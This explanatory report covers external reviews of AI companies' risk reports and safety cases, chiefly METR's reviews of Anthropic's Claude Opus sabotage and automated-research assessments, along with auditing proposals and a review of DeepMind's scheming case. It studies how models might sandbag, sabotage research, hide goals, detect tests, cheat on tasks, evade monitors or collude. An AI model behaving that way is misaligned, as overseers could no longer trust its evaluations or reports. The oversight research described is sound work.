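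A reviewer can also test an argument without new data, as some of the minor issues show. Anthropic thought Opus 4 had little reason to feign weakness, because a model that seems unreliable gets less important work and fewer chances for sabotage. METR replied that a patient model might accept this in order to mislead researchers about how fast AI was improving, and wait for a better opportunity. Anthropic also expected that if the model deliberately worked badly, a particular experiment would take at most three times as long to implement. METR replied that a model could do as much damage by steering researchers towards the wrong experiments.

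METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because it did not think Opus 4 was capable enough. It believed the model might do hour-long programming tasks reliably if someone paid for a very large number of attempts, but thought catastrophic sabotage would take far more ability. Experience with earlier models also reassured it. METR considered it unlikely that Opus 4 was hiding bad goals, and thought the model was too limited to pose a significant sabotage risk even if it was hiding them.

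Anthropic can't rely on the same reasoning for long, because each new model weakens the argument from limited ability. The case then depends more on the tests and written reasoning that METR had questioned. Anthropic itself expected that its models might fairly soon be able to subvert many of the methods it had used. For future reports, METR recommended testing whether monitors catch models that researchers have deliberately made to misbehave, and developing ways to estimate an upper limit on the abilities of models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours.

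### The internal review

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the same report in parallel. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote its review. According to Bowman, they had access to the same information as the authors, checked the facts, and did their own analysis of many results. They disagreed with some of the framing but agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic published their review alongside METR's.

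Employees who review their own company know how it works and can often find the right person to ask, while METR had to spend time working out what to request. Bowman called the external review "tricky to set up" and said it took several attempts to settle which files to share and what sort of comments to ask for. But METR was freer to give an unwelcome verdict, since it had no financial relationship with Anthropic beyond free access to models. METR's confidentiality agreement let Anthropic read the review before publication, but Anthropic changed nothing.

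The agreement between METR and the internal review is weaker evidence than two separate assessments would have been. Both teams started from Anthropic's report and its list of nine pathways, and METR had read a draft of the internal review. If the list omitted an important pathway, both could have missed it for the same reason. To reduce this risk, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, an outside review from 2026, advises reviewers to work out their own pathways and compare them with the developer's.

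Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic largely agreed with both reviews but did not endorse every concern. They thought more time would have settled some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus. This was probably the right choice for a practice run, because readers learned more from the open disagreements than they would have from a later report that smoothed them over.

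### Relying on good faith

METR said it had more access for this review than for any of its previous evaluations. It also warned that it had to assume Anthropic was answering honestly for many claims, and that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to deceive it. A dishonest company could give false answers to the checklist, leave damaging files out of the material it shared, or tell its employees what to say. METR had only one interview and could not inspect training records itself, so it would have had little chance of noticing.

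One outside commentator thought a review like this could give a reasonably accurate picture as long as companies and their employees did not brazenly lie, but doubted it would work as well once the risks were large and the company was under more pressure. The commentator especially worried that a company might choose a biased reviewer. Anthropic had little reason to deceive anyone in 2025, because Opus 4 was already on sale, the report had no formal role in the company's safety policy, and few people expected the model to cause a catastrophe. A company that stood to lose a major release would have a much stronger motive to deceive.

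## Rules for choosing reviewers and giving them access, early 2026

When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025, no written rules governed who could be a reviewer or what reviewers could see. In the first half of 2026, a large group of researchers proposed general rules for such reviews, Anthropic wrote its own, and a British think tank examined the security risks of giving outsiders access.

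### Auditing the whole company

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed "frontier AI auditing". Auditors would use confidential information to verify a company's claims about safety and security. They would also compare the company's systems and practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. Some contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might carry out such audits, so they have experience of the work but also a stake in the idea.

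The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. Auditors would look at the company's models, its computing hardware, and how its managers make decisions. An auditor who tested only a released product could miss a more dangerous model that the company uses internally.

Audits differ in depth, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence each one supports.

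| Level | Length | What auditors get | Confidence it supports | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of one system, some documents, written statements from the company | No glaring problems in that system | Abilities that are hard to draw out, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | A partial view of the model's internals, samples of training logs, full safety cases, staff interviews | Moderate, mostly from evidence the auditors gathered themselves | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
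| AAL-3 | Several years | All models and training data, and authority to examine any decision | The conclusion is highly likely to be true | Deception that also compromises the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The conclusion holds even if the company tries hard to cheat | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

An AAL-1 audit might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks, which is mainly a test result. Auditors would begin to validate the company's reasoning at AAL-2, where they would check most or all of a safety case and rerun some of the company's own tests.

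METR's 2025 review falls between the two. METR read Anthropic's full argument, as an AAL-2 auditor would, but it interviewed only one employee and accepted many of the company's answers without verifying them.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable at the time. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year if companies and auditors agreed on standard methods and how to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but both dates were uncertain and depended on large investments soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

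They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit at least $1 million, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. METR was spending about $13 million a year in 2025, so its whole budget would have paid for at most 13 AAL-2 audits.

### Keeping auditors independent and audits current

An auditor may soften a finding to win the next contract, even if the fee for this one doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues therefore want research into ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they audit, with progress by the end of 2026. They also propose several safeguards:

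- Lead auditors should own no shares in the company, and everyone else on the team should disclose any they hold.
- Audit firms should avoid relying on one client for a large share of their income. Other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15%, but there are so few frontier companies that AI auditors might need a higher one.
- Firms should keep auditing strictly separate from consulting.
- People who move between AI companies and audit firms should observe a cooling-off period. If that leaves too few experts, a recent employee could work on a narrow technical question but not lead the audit.
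- Contracts should follow standard terms, which would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor.

A non-profit body with government-approved standards would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The United States created a similar body for financial auditors after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. If an AI company refused access without good reason, auditors would count the refusal against it.

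To keep findings current, auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would each trigger a separate review, and automated monitoring would cover the fastest-changing parts of a system. Each certificate would list the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it covered. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger a new audit.

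### When Anthropic must have a review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24 and introduced external review of whole Risk Reports. Under the previous policy, from October 2024, Anthropic had expected outside validation only for threats of theft. Anthropic later amended the new policy four times, and on December 2, 2026 it still listed version 3.4, from July, as current.

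Much of the wording is aspirational. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says it will "work toward a practice" of seeking comprehensive, public reviews. It calls this an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for such work.

Anthropic firmly commits to a review in two cases. The first is a Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if someone who reads only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets this description. The second is a request from the Trust, which can cover all or part of any Risk Report.

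A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. Helping novices make a biological weapon would not be enough. Anthropic could therefore publish a heavily redacted assessment of biological risk without outside review, unless the Trust asked for one or the same report covered a model that had crossed the research threshold.

In February the research threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July there were two ways to meet it. The first was for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second was for Anthropic to observe or expect AI progress at twice the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely.

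Anthropic illustrates the doubling with an example. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency would each normally triple in a year, the combined gain would be ninefold, and two such years of progress in one would bring an 81-fold gain. The July version also excludes cases where AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors keep the overall pace constant or slowing. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should capture the start of a dramatic, self-reinforcing acceleration.

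Whether a review is mandatory thus depends on a difficult estimate that Anthropic makes itself, and outsiders might want to check that estimate first. The EU Code's exception for "similarly safe" models has the same weakness.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published its judgement that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The review rule refers to a *model* that crosses the threshold, so the filing does not settle whether the next Risk Report needs an outside review. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

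A request from the Trust avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on any threshold. But the Trust has to choose to request a review, and the review may stay private. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that the Trust had not asked for a review.

### Whom Anthropic may choose

Reviewers must have significant experience testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies. They must also know how such tests can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its trainers' aims.

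The reviewing organisation, its reviewers and everyone above them in the organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people may have a relative, romantic partner or housemate at Anthropic.

Anthropic also wants reviewers whose incentives favour candour. For example, it wants to avoid teams whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on work with Anthropic and similar companies. This test is weak because a firm that earned 90% of its income from AI companies would not depend on them entirely. The policy doesn't set a cooling-off period for former employees or specify who should pay for the review. Brundage and colleagues would be considerably stricter on these points.

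Since April 29, the Trust has had to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. Originally, Anthropic only had to consult it. Executives still propose the candidates, but the approval requirement makes it harder for them to pick someone undemanding. Many of the other rules lack this safeguard.

### What reviewers get, and when

Anthropic commits to giving reviewers a nearly complete Risk Report. It can remove passages only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and it says sensitivity alone is not a sufficient reason. It "expects" to spend some time answering questions. The policy does not promise access to the model, test transcripts, training records or employees, though METR had received some of these in 2025. A reviewer with only the report could find a gap in the argument but might not be able to tell whether the evidence was sound. In October 2026, Anthropic went further than its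 policy and began giving a METR team access like an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

The timing of reviews limits their influence on decisions. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the Risk Report, then send it to the board and the Trust. External reviewers receive it within the following week, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. By then the executives have normally made their decision, and many of the models in the report are already in use. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and that it may require this later.

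Earlier reviews would matter most when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that competitors pose similar risks anyway. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must approve the report. An outside opinion on whether the comparison is fair would help them, but the rules allow them to decide before they receive one.

Besides judging the report's information and reasoning, reviewers must assess the redactions in the public version. They describe in general terms what Anthropic removed, state whether they accept its reasons, and judge whether it fairly balanced its own interests against the public's. They also say whether any removed passage matters to their disagreements with the report, which is especially useful to outsiders, who otherwise can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a weak step in the argument.

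The policy requires reviewers to protect confidential information, including a model's size, cost and design. They may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. The policy gives Anthropic no right to redact the review or veto its publication. It also doesn't require Anthropic to answer the review or change anything in response.

The main changes between February and July were these:

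| Subject | Version 3.0 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the Trust | Anthropic consults it about reviewers | It approves reviewers and can request a review |
| Division of the work | No provision for splitting a report | Different reviewers may take different sections |
| Employees who see the full report | All staff with regular clearance | At least 200 |
| Redactions in the public report | No duty to disclose each one | Anthropic must disclose each one and aims to give a brief reason |
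| Internal feedback on drafts | From "separate internal reviewers" | From inside the company, with no requirement that reviewers be separate |

The new powers for the Trust and the disclosure of redactions make the system stronger. Splitting a report lets a biologist review the biology and a security specialist review the security, but it also means that no outside reviewer has to read the whole argument. For example, a biology section might assume that thieves cannot steal the model, and the biologist might never see the evidence for that assumption.

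The smaller readership inside Anthropic is also a drawback, because Anthropic relies on employees who know the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much. The company limited access because some information was both highly sensitive and material to the risk assessment, and because the company was growing. Two hundred readers are still a substantial check, provided that some of them have the expertise to notice a misleading omission and feel free to report it.

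### How other companies compare

GovAI hoped that other companies would copy Anthropic's Risk Reports, but worried that some would use the rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 included a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, but those scores are too old to show what OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI promise now. As written, Anthropic's policy gives reviewers more freedom than OpenAI's contracts, which require testers to get OpenAI's approval before publishing.

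The White House Accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed, does not define who counts as independent or qualified. Anthropic tries to do so in its policy.

### The security objection to deep access

Companies often give security as a reason for restricting what outsiders see. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London, examined this concern in a project that Google supported. The resulting paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, some from AI companies. At least five contributors to the January auditing proposal also took part.

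An attacker could steal an evaluator's password, or an evaluator could leak something by accident or on purpose. Hurel and colleagues give the example of Meta's LLaMA model, which appeared in full on the file-sharing network BitTorrent after Meta gave it to approved outside researchers in February 2023. Their other examples mostly involve customers, employees, contractors and criminals. They acknowledge that some threats are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents.

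They use an Access–Risk Matrix to rate how much each kind of access would help someone cause each kind of harm. "High" means an attack would be significantly harder without that access. "Medium" means the access would help meaningfully, and "low" means it would help only a little or indirectly. The table shows part of the matrix.

| Kind of access | Stealing the model | Tampering with it | Getting round its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
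|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading answers | Medium | Not rated | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not rated | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | Not rated | Low | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that every kind of access carries some risk. They rate the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest, and prompting the model and seeing its test results as the least risky overall. They call the ratings indicative, and the ratings do not measure how likely a particular evaluator is to cause harm. For instance, a reviewer who can only prompt a model already on sale adds little to the danger from its millions of ordinary users.

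Under the matrix, companies have a much better reason to guard the weights than to withhold their reasoning about risk. A reviewer can look for a missing pathway or an overconfident conclusion in documents and test results without being able to copy or alter the model. These materials still need protection, because a threat model could show attackers what to target and test results could reveal weaknesses in the safeguards.

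Checking some claims takes deeper access. METR could not measure for itself how training had affected Opus 4's written reasoning, and a reviewer would need training records or earlier versions of the model to do so. The matrix rates training data as highly useful to anyone trying to build a similar model, so companies have a stronger case for caution about sharing it.

### Controls on reviewers

Hurel and colleagues do not argue for keeping reviewers out. They propose controls for each kind of risk, some for the developer to run and others for both sides to share:

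- **Theft of the model.** Evaluators work in secure computing environments that do not let them export anything. Both sides log sessions, and evaluators pass security screening and later destroy any data they hold.
- **Copying the developer's methods.** The developer approves access on a need-to-know basis, limits it to the task and reviews the pattern of evaluators' queries.
- **Stolen passwords.** Evaluators use hardware security keys, and have their own security checked before they start.
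- **Access that outlasts the job.** Accounts expire automatically, and both sides go through a checklist when the work ends.
- **Discovery of dangerous abilities.** Evaluators report them to the developer within an agreed number of hours, and contracts protect researchers who act in good faith.

Most of these are ordinary security measures and would not weaken a review, though small nonprofits may struggle with the cost. The need-to-know rule is more troublesome, because a developer that has overlooked a pathway won't think to share the files that would reveal it. Reviewers could reduce this problem if they were allowed to see a list of the relevant documents, request any of them, and publicly report any refusals.

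The developer's review of queries also conflicts with the January proposal. Brundage and colleagues want to stop companies from observing auditors' tests, because a company that knows the questions can prepare its next model for them. Hurel and colleagues want someone to notice if an evaluator is quietly extracting the model's abilities. Much of both concerns would be addressed if an independent party kept the logs and opened them only when an automated alarm was triggered.

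Technology may eventually make it easier to give reviewers some kinds of access. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software from the nonprofit OpenMined that lets an evaluator test a company's model without the evaluator revealing its tests or the company revealing its model. By January 2026, they had used it only on small systems not in commercial use.

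## Reviews that found gaps in the argument, spring 2026

Three reviews from March to May 2026 found claims that went further than the AI companies' evidence. METR published the first in March, on an Anthropic report about Claude Opus 4.6. It had started that review nearly two weeks before Anthropic's new rules for external review took effect on February 24. A separate team reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case in April. In May, METR published a more critical review of another Anthropic argument about Claude Opus 4.6.

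### Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February, it judged that the model could not fully replace an entry-level researcher, but its tests could no longer show this clearly. It therefore wrote a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had for Opus 4, and again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the version it received on February 11. A second METR review with the same title (2026) covers the version Anthropic revised by March 3.

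| Anthropic's claim | METR's view, February 11 version | METR's view, March 3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Its training is relatively unlikely to produce lasting dangerous goals | Mostly agrees | Agrees |
| Its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agrees | Agrees |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Limits on hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards | Agrees | Agrees |
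| The overall risk is very low but not negligible | Agrees | Agrees |

METR was uncertain about the third claim because of one of its two main disagreements, about the tests for dangerous goals. Anthropic relied heavily on new scenarios that it generated for each run. METR expected that the model could still recognise them as artificial, and wanted Anthropic to measure how often this happened and whether it changed the model's behaviour.

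METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, which suggested that the tests might have missed more serious misbehaviour. One of METR's examples of misbehaviour was cheating. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR checked the two models differently.

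The other main disagreement was about what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. Anthropic offered little evidence of an upper limit. Its chief evidence was a survey of 16 employees, which METR doubted would reliably catch a worrying new ability. METR wanted testable predictions, such as which long tasks the model would fail. It also wanted Anthropic to train a model to hide its reasoning and measure how well it could. METR's own preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5, with its written reasoning turned off, could sometimes evade monitors.

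Anthropic privately told METR about faults in one of Anthropic's experiments, which tested whether the model could complete a suspicious side task without being noticed. The model's true score was probably lower than the published one. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but thought undetected errors in the other experiments were slightly more likely.

METR agreed with the overall conclusion partly because of what happened after the release. By March the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks, and no major incident or dramatic new ability had become known. METR wrote that it would otherwise have been less confident.

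### Why METR published two versions

METR (2026) recommends its review of the February 11 version because that review describes the report as METR first received it. If METR had published only the later review, readers could not have seen the problems that Anthropic fixed or judged whether the review had any effect. The 2025 review left readers with a similar problem.

After Anthropic's revisions, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. The first significant issue was that Anthropic had looked for the source of dangerous goals mainly in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results. METR pointed out that such goals could plausibly arise in other stages too. The second was that Anthropic had not clearly stated which abilities a model would need for sabotage.

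Both main disagreements remained, and Anthropic's argument still lacked an assumption. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage research at rival AI companies. METR thought this argument would be much weaker if a major rival used Claude on a large scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic had listed the absence of such use as an assumption, and METR wanted it restored.

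METR also recommended changes to safeguards. Anthropic was monitoring about 10% of the use of its programming tool, Claude Code, and METR suggested getting closer to 100%. It advised using several different AI models to check training tasks for bad incentives, since a single model might miss a problem or collude with the model in training.

### What the 16-person survey could show

The survey mattered more in METR's next review. In February Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed four kinds of catastrophic risk, and METR reviewed the five-page section on automated research and development. Anthropic fears that AI could speed up research so much that it upsets the balance of power between countries, or that AI systems with dangerous goals could use new technology to take control. It thinks more could be at stake here than in any of its other threat models. Its argument that Opus 4.6 posed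 very little risk had four steps:

1. Opus 4.6 cannot replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It therefore cannot fully automate AI research.
3. AI research gives early warning for other fields, so the model cannot automate those either.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is therefore very low.

Anthropic had designed tests to establish the first step, but Opus 4.6 scored too high for the tests to do so. It scored 0.613 on one set of research tasks, and Anthropic could rule out the ability of an entry-level researcher only if the score was below 0.6. On another task it made a piece of code run 427 times faster, well above the 300-fold threshold that represented 40 hours of expert work. In the system card, which reports a new model's test results, Anthropic called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said it rested primarily on the survey.

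Anthropic asked 16 technical employees whether better tools and supporting software could make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. It then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely" and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

| | Unlikely | Likely with improvements | Already possible | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
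| First answers | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Anthropic's summary after the follow-up | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| METR's corrected count | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains the last row. One of the five never directly said the chance was below 50%. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but Anthropic had still counted the missing answer as a no. METR had made a similar mistake in March, when it wrote that all five had changed their answers. It learned otherwise only through later correspondence.

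Correcting the count would not have fixed the argument, because the lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Even if all 16 employees had chosen it from the start, each could have meant any probability below 50%, whether 1% or 45%. Anthropic's case for very low risk depended on the model being unable to replace a researcher, so a 40% chance that it could would have weakened that case, though it would not have meant a 40% chance of catastrophe.

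A larger survey with the same form would have had the same problem. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write in any percentage. It also recommended surveying more people, though it rated the small sample a minor issue. Even if the 16 respondents had been a random sample and had all said no, up to about 17% of the staff could have disagreed, at 95% confidence.

Employees may also be poor judges of the question. METR's randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI changes their work. It especially doubted that staff who had not used a model much could judge how far it might improve with better tools. Some of the use Anthropic asked about was of versions before the final one.

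The follow-up may also have introduced bias. According to Anthropic, the five people it contacted had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but noted that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. Because Anthropic contacted only these five, the follow-up could lower the number of worrying answers but not raise it, and it could not reveal whether any of the other 11 had misread the question.

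The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. On the form, Anthropic told employees that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model needed the next level of safeguards, and asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered this a minor issue and recommended more neutral language.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) had a similar reaction to the system card. In his post *Claude Opus 4.6*, he responded "Yikes" to Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey. But he thought Anthropic was right to release the model with its existing safeguards, and that other companies' systems for making such decisions were worse.

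### Faster research without full automation

METR also found a flaw in the threat model itself, which would have remained even if all 16 employees had correctly put the chance at zero. Anthropic had argued that risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not *fully* automate research. METR objected that AI might greatly speed up research even if people still did part of it, for example if people chose what to study and AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results.

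As a hypothetical example, suppose a team spends 20% of its time choosing what to study and 80% doing the work. If AI does the work ten times as fast, a project that used to take 100 days takes 28, making it about 3.6 times as fast. The team still makes every decision about direction, so the AI hasn't completely replaced anyone. However fast the AI is, the project could be at most five times as fast, because choosing the direction still takes 20 days. Delays such as waiting for computing power would reduce the gain.

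The weaknesses employees reported in Opus 4.6 would not necessarily prevent this. They said the model could not manage an ambiguous week-long task alone and did not understand the company's priorities. But a person could set the priorities and break the work into clearer pieces. Anthropic thought the model might be approaching an entry-level researcher's ability on well-defined tasks.

Anthropic did have some evidence about speed. In the same survey, employees' estimates of how much the model increased their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% (a doubling). These estimates do not show that the company's research as a whole was going twice as fast, and METR has reason to doubt such estimates. Anthropic also tracked how quickly its models were improving. It thought the pace had been fairly steady for about a year, but had low confidence in this.

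The company's safety recommendations for the whole industry covered models that "otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams, so it clearly knew that partial automation could be dangerous. But in its argument about Opus 4.6, it inferred "low risk" directly from "cannot fully automate". To support that conclusion, it would have needed to estimate how much the model was speeding up research and explain why that was safe. METR recommended reporting metrics that might give earlier warning, such as spending on AI research and gains in algorithmic efficiency.

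METR also wanted an argument for the third step, that AI research gives early warning for other fields. It thought this was probably true, but Anthropic had not supported it by comparing AI with human experts across fields or in any other way. METR lacked the expertise in biology and cybersecurity to investigate the claim in depth.

### Why METR still agreed

METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's Risk Report inadequate. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only the report to rely on. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in the important fields, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a dangerous area of science.

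Anthropic had also privately given METR details of how its staff used the model, examples of the model's mistakes, and further test results. METR found these useful but still needed the outside evidence to be confident.

That evidence supports the conclusion, but Anthropic could not have relied on most of it when it released the model, because months of uneventful public use come only after a release. A company that keeps a model for its own researchers never gets that evidence. The lack of public reports is also weaker evidence about AI research than about other fields, since an AI company might speed up its own work without outsiders noticing.

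METR's grades understate how weak it found the argument. It rated the worst flaws "significant" rather than "critical" because it calls a flaw critical only if the flaw makes it disagree with the main conclusion. METR wrote that without the outside evidence, it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some of the issues critical if the answers had not reassured it.

### Dates and the right to publish

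Both reviews began after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6.

| Step | Sabotage report | Section on automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Review begins | February 11 | March 6 |
| METR sends a list of disagreements | No separate list | March 25 |
| METR sends a draft review | February 25 | April 14 |
| METR sends Anthropic two final versions | March 4 | April 27 |
| METR publishes | March 12 | May 8 |

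The second review took nine weeks, about twice as long as the first. Anthropic's new policy asks for comments within 30 days, but METR was still testing how such reviews should work.

METR again wrote one review of the original text and another that allowed for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. In the second, it dropped its objections to the miscounted answer and to Anthropic's omission of the word "modest" from its report. Employees had answered a question about "modest" improvements to the supporting software, so leaving the word out made the result sound slightly stronger. METR recommended the review of the original text and promised a further review if Anthropic's actual changes materially affected its views.

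METR's nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic redact sensitive information from both reviews or veto their publication. Anthropic redacted nothing from the May review. In March, METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how training changed between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and said this did not affect its major conclusions. METR was allowed to say publicly that it was reviewing each report, so people would probably have noticed if a review never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto, and Anthropic's rules for formal reviews already leave out the veto.

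### The Google DeepMind safety case

Stephen Barrett and six colleagues reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case using published documents, with very little contact with the company, and described the review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. All but one belong to an AI governance taskforce at Arcadia Impact, including Robin Bloomfield, who is also at City St George's, University of London. The exception is Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, which had scored companies' safety frameworks in 2025.

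Google DeepMind had argued in 2025 that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument had two premises:

1. To cause severe harm this way, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans *and* have at least a basic understanding of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, as its poor results on tests of both indicate.

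If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, and Google DeepMind does not have to show that the model has good goals. A reviewer can challenge the first premise by finding a way to cause severe harm without one of the abilities, or the second by showing that the tests do not measure those abilities well.

The team used Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield helped develop, which aims to resolve every credible doubt that could change an argument's conclusion. Reviewers check each step for "defeaters", or reasons it might fail. Each member first read the safety case alone and wrote down concerns. The team then checked the logic, worked out its own pathways to harm, searched for counterexamples and weighed the evidence. Finally, it wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case does not justify using the model.

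### Gaps in the safety case

Some of the gaps were in how Google DeepMind defined its claim. It had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own limits, including losses above $1 billion or more than 100 deaths from a single incident. It had also not explained whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use. It was also unclear whether "the model" included the tools and long-term memory it might have in practice, which could make it more capable than the version Google DeepMind tested.

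Barrett and colleagues cited two accidents as evidence against the first premise. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both accidents required only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks, not stealth.

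The CrowdStrike example is stronger, because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion limit. Both incidents were honest mistakes, while Google DeepMind was writing about deliberate sabotage. But a model could make a similar change on purpose, and might need to get it past only one careless check. The accidents show that the first premise needs more support, but not that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have done the same.

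Google DeepMind had supported that premise by comparing AI with its human employees. It claimed that people working under normal oversight could not cause severe harm, and labelled the evidence "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had stopped all but the most skilled people, with no formal threat model or worked examples. They also thought AI differs from employees in important ways, because it works faster, produces more than people can check, and can make the same mistake in many places at once.

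Some of the team's own pathways did not depend on scheming. Employees might rely too much on AI and let safety practices weaken, leaving openings for a later model to exploit. Ordinary unreliability could also cause severe harm. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind meant its argument to cover mistakes, or people misusing a scheming model.

On the second premise, the reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the two abilities on the tasks tested, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack them in real use. Google DeepMind had also not shown that the model performed as well as it could on the tests.

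The conclusion might not have held for long in any case. It relied on the model lacking the ability to plan and to understand its own situation. Both abilities make a model more useful, so the company had a commercial reason to improve them. The reviewers wanted the safety case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

The reviewers assessed the safety case as if Google DeepMind had used it to decide whether to deploy the model, and by that standard these gaps are serious. They could not establish whether the company had used it that way or whether the document was exploratory research, in which case many of the gaps would matter less. They praised the company for explaining its argument, publishing its tests and naming some of its own doubts. They did not estimate how likely the model was to cause severe harm.

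### What the team learned about reviewing

Six people each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total, and completed only one round of comments. The reviewers acknowledged that companies under commercial pressure would want a faster process, but they did not know whether one was possible.

Closer contact with Google DeepMind might have saved the review team time. The company clarified its main claim before the project and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. In between, the team reconstructed information that the company might already have had, such as a list of pathways to harm. With regular contact, the team could have sent the safety case back early and asked for the missing material. METR, by contrast, settled several objections by asking Anthropic questions, and learned about the missing survey answer the same way.

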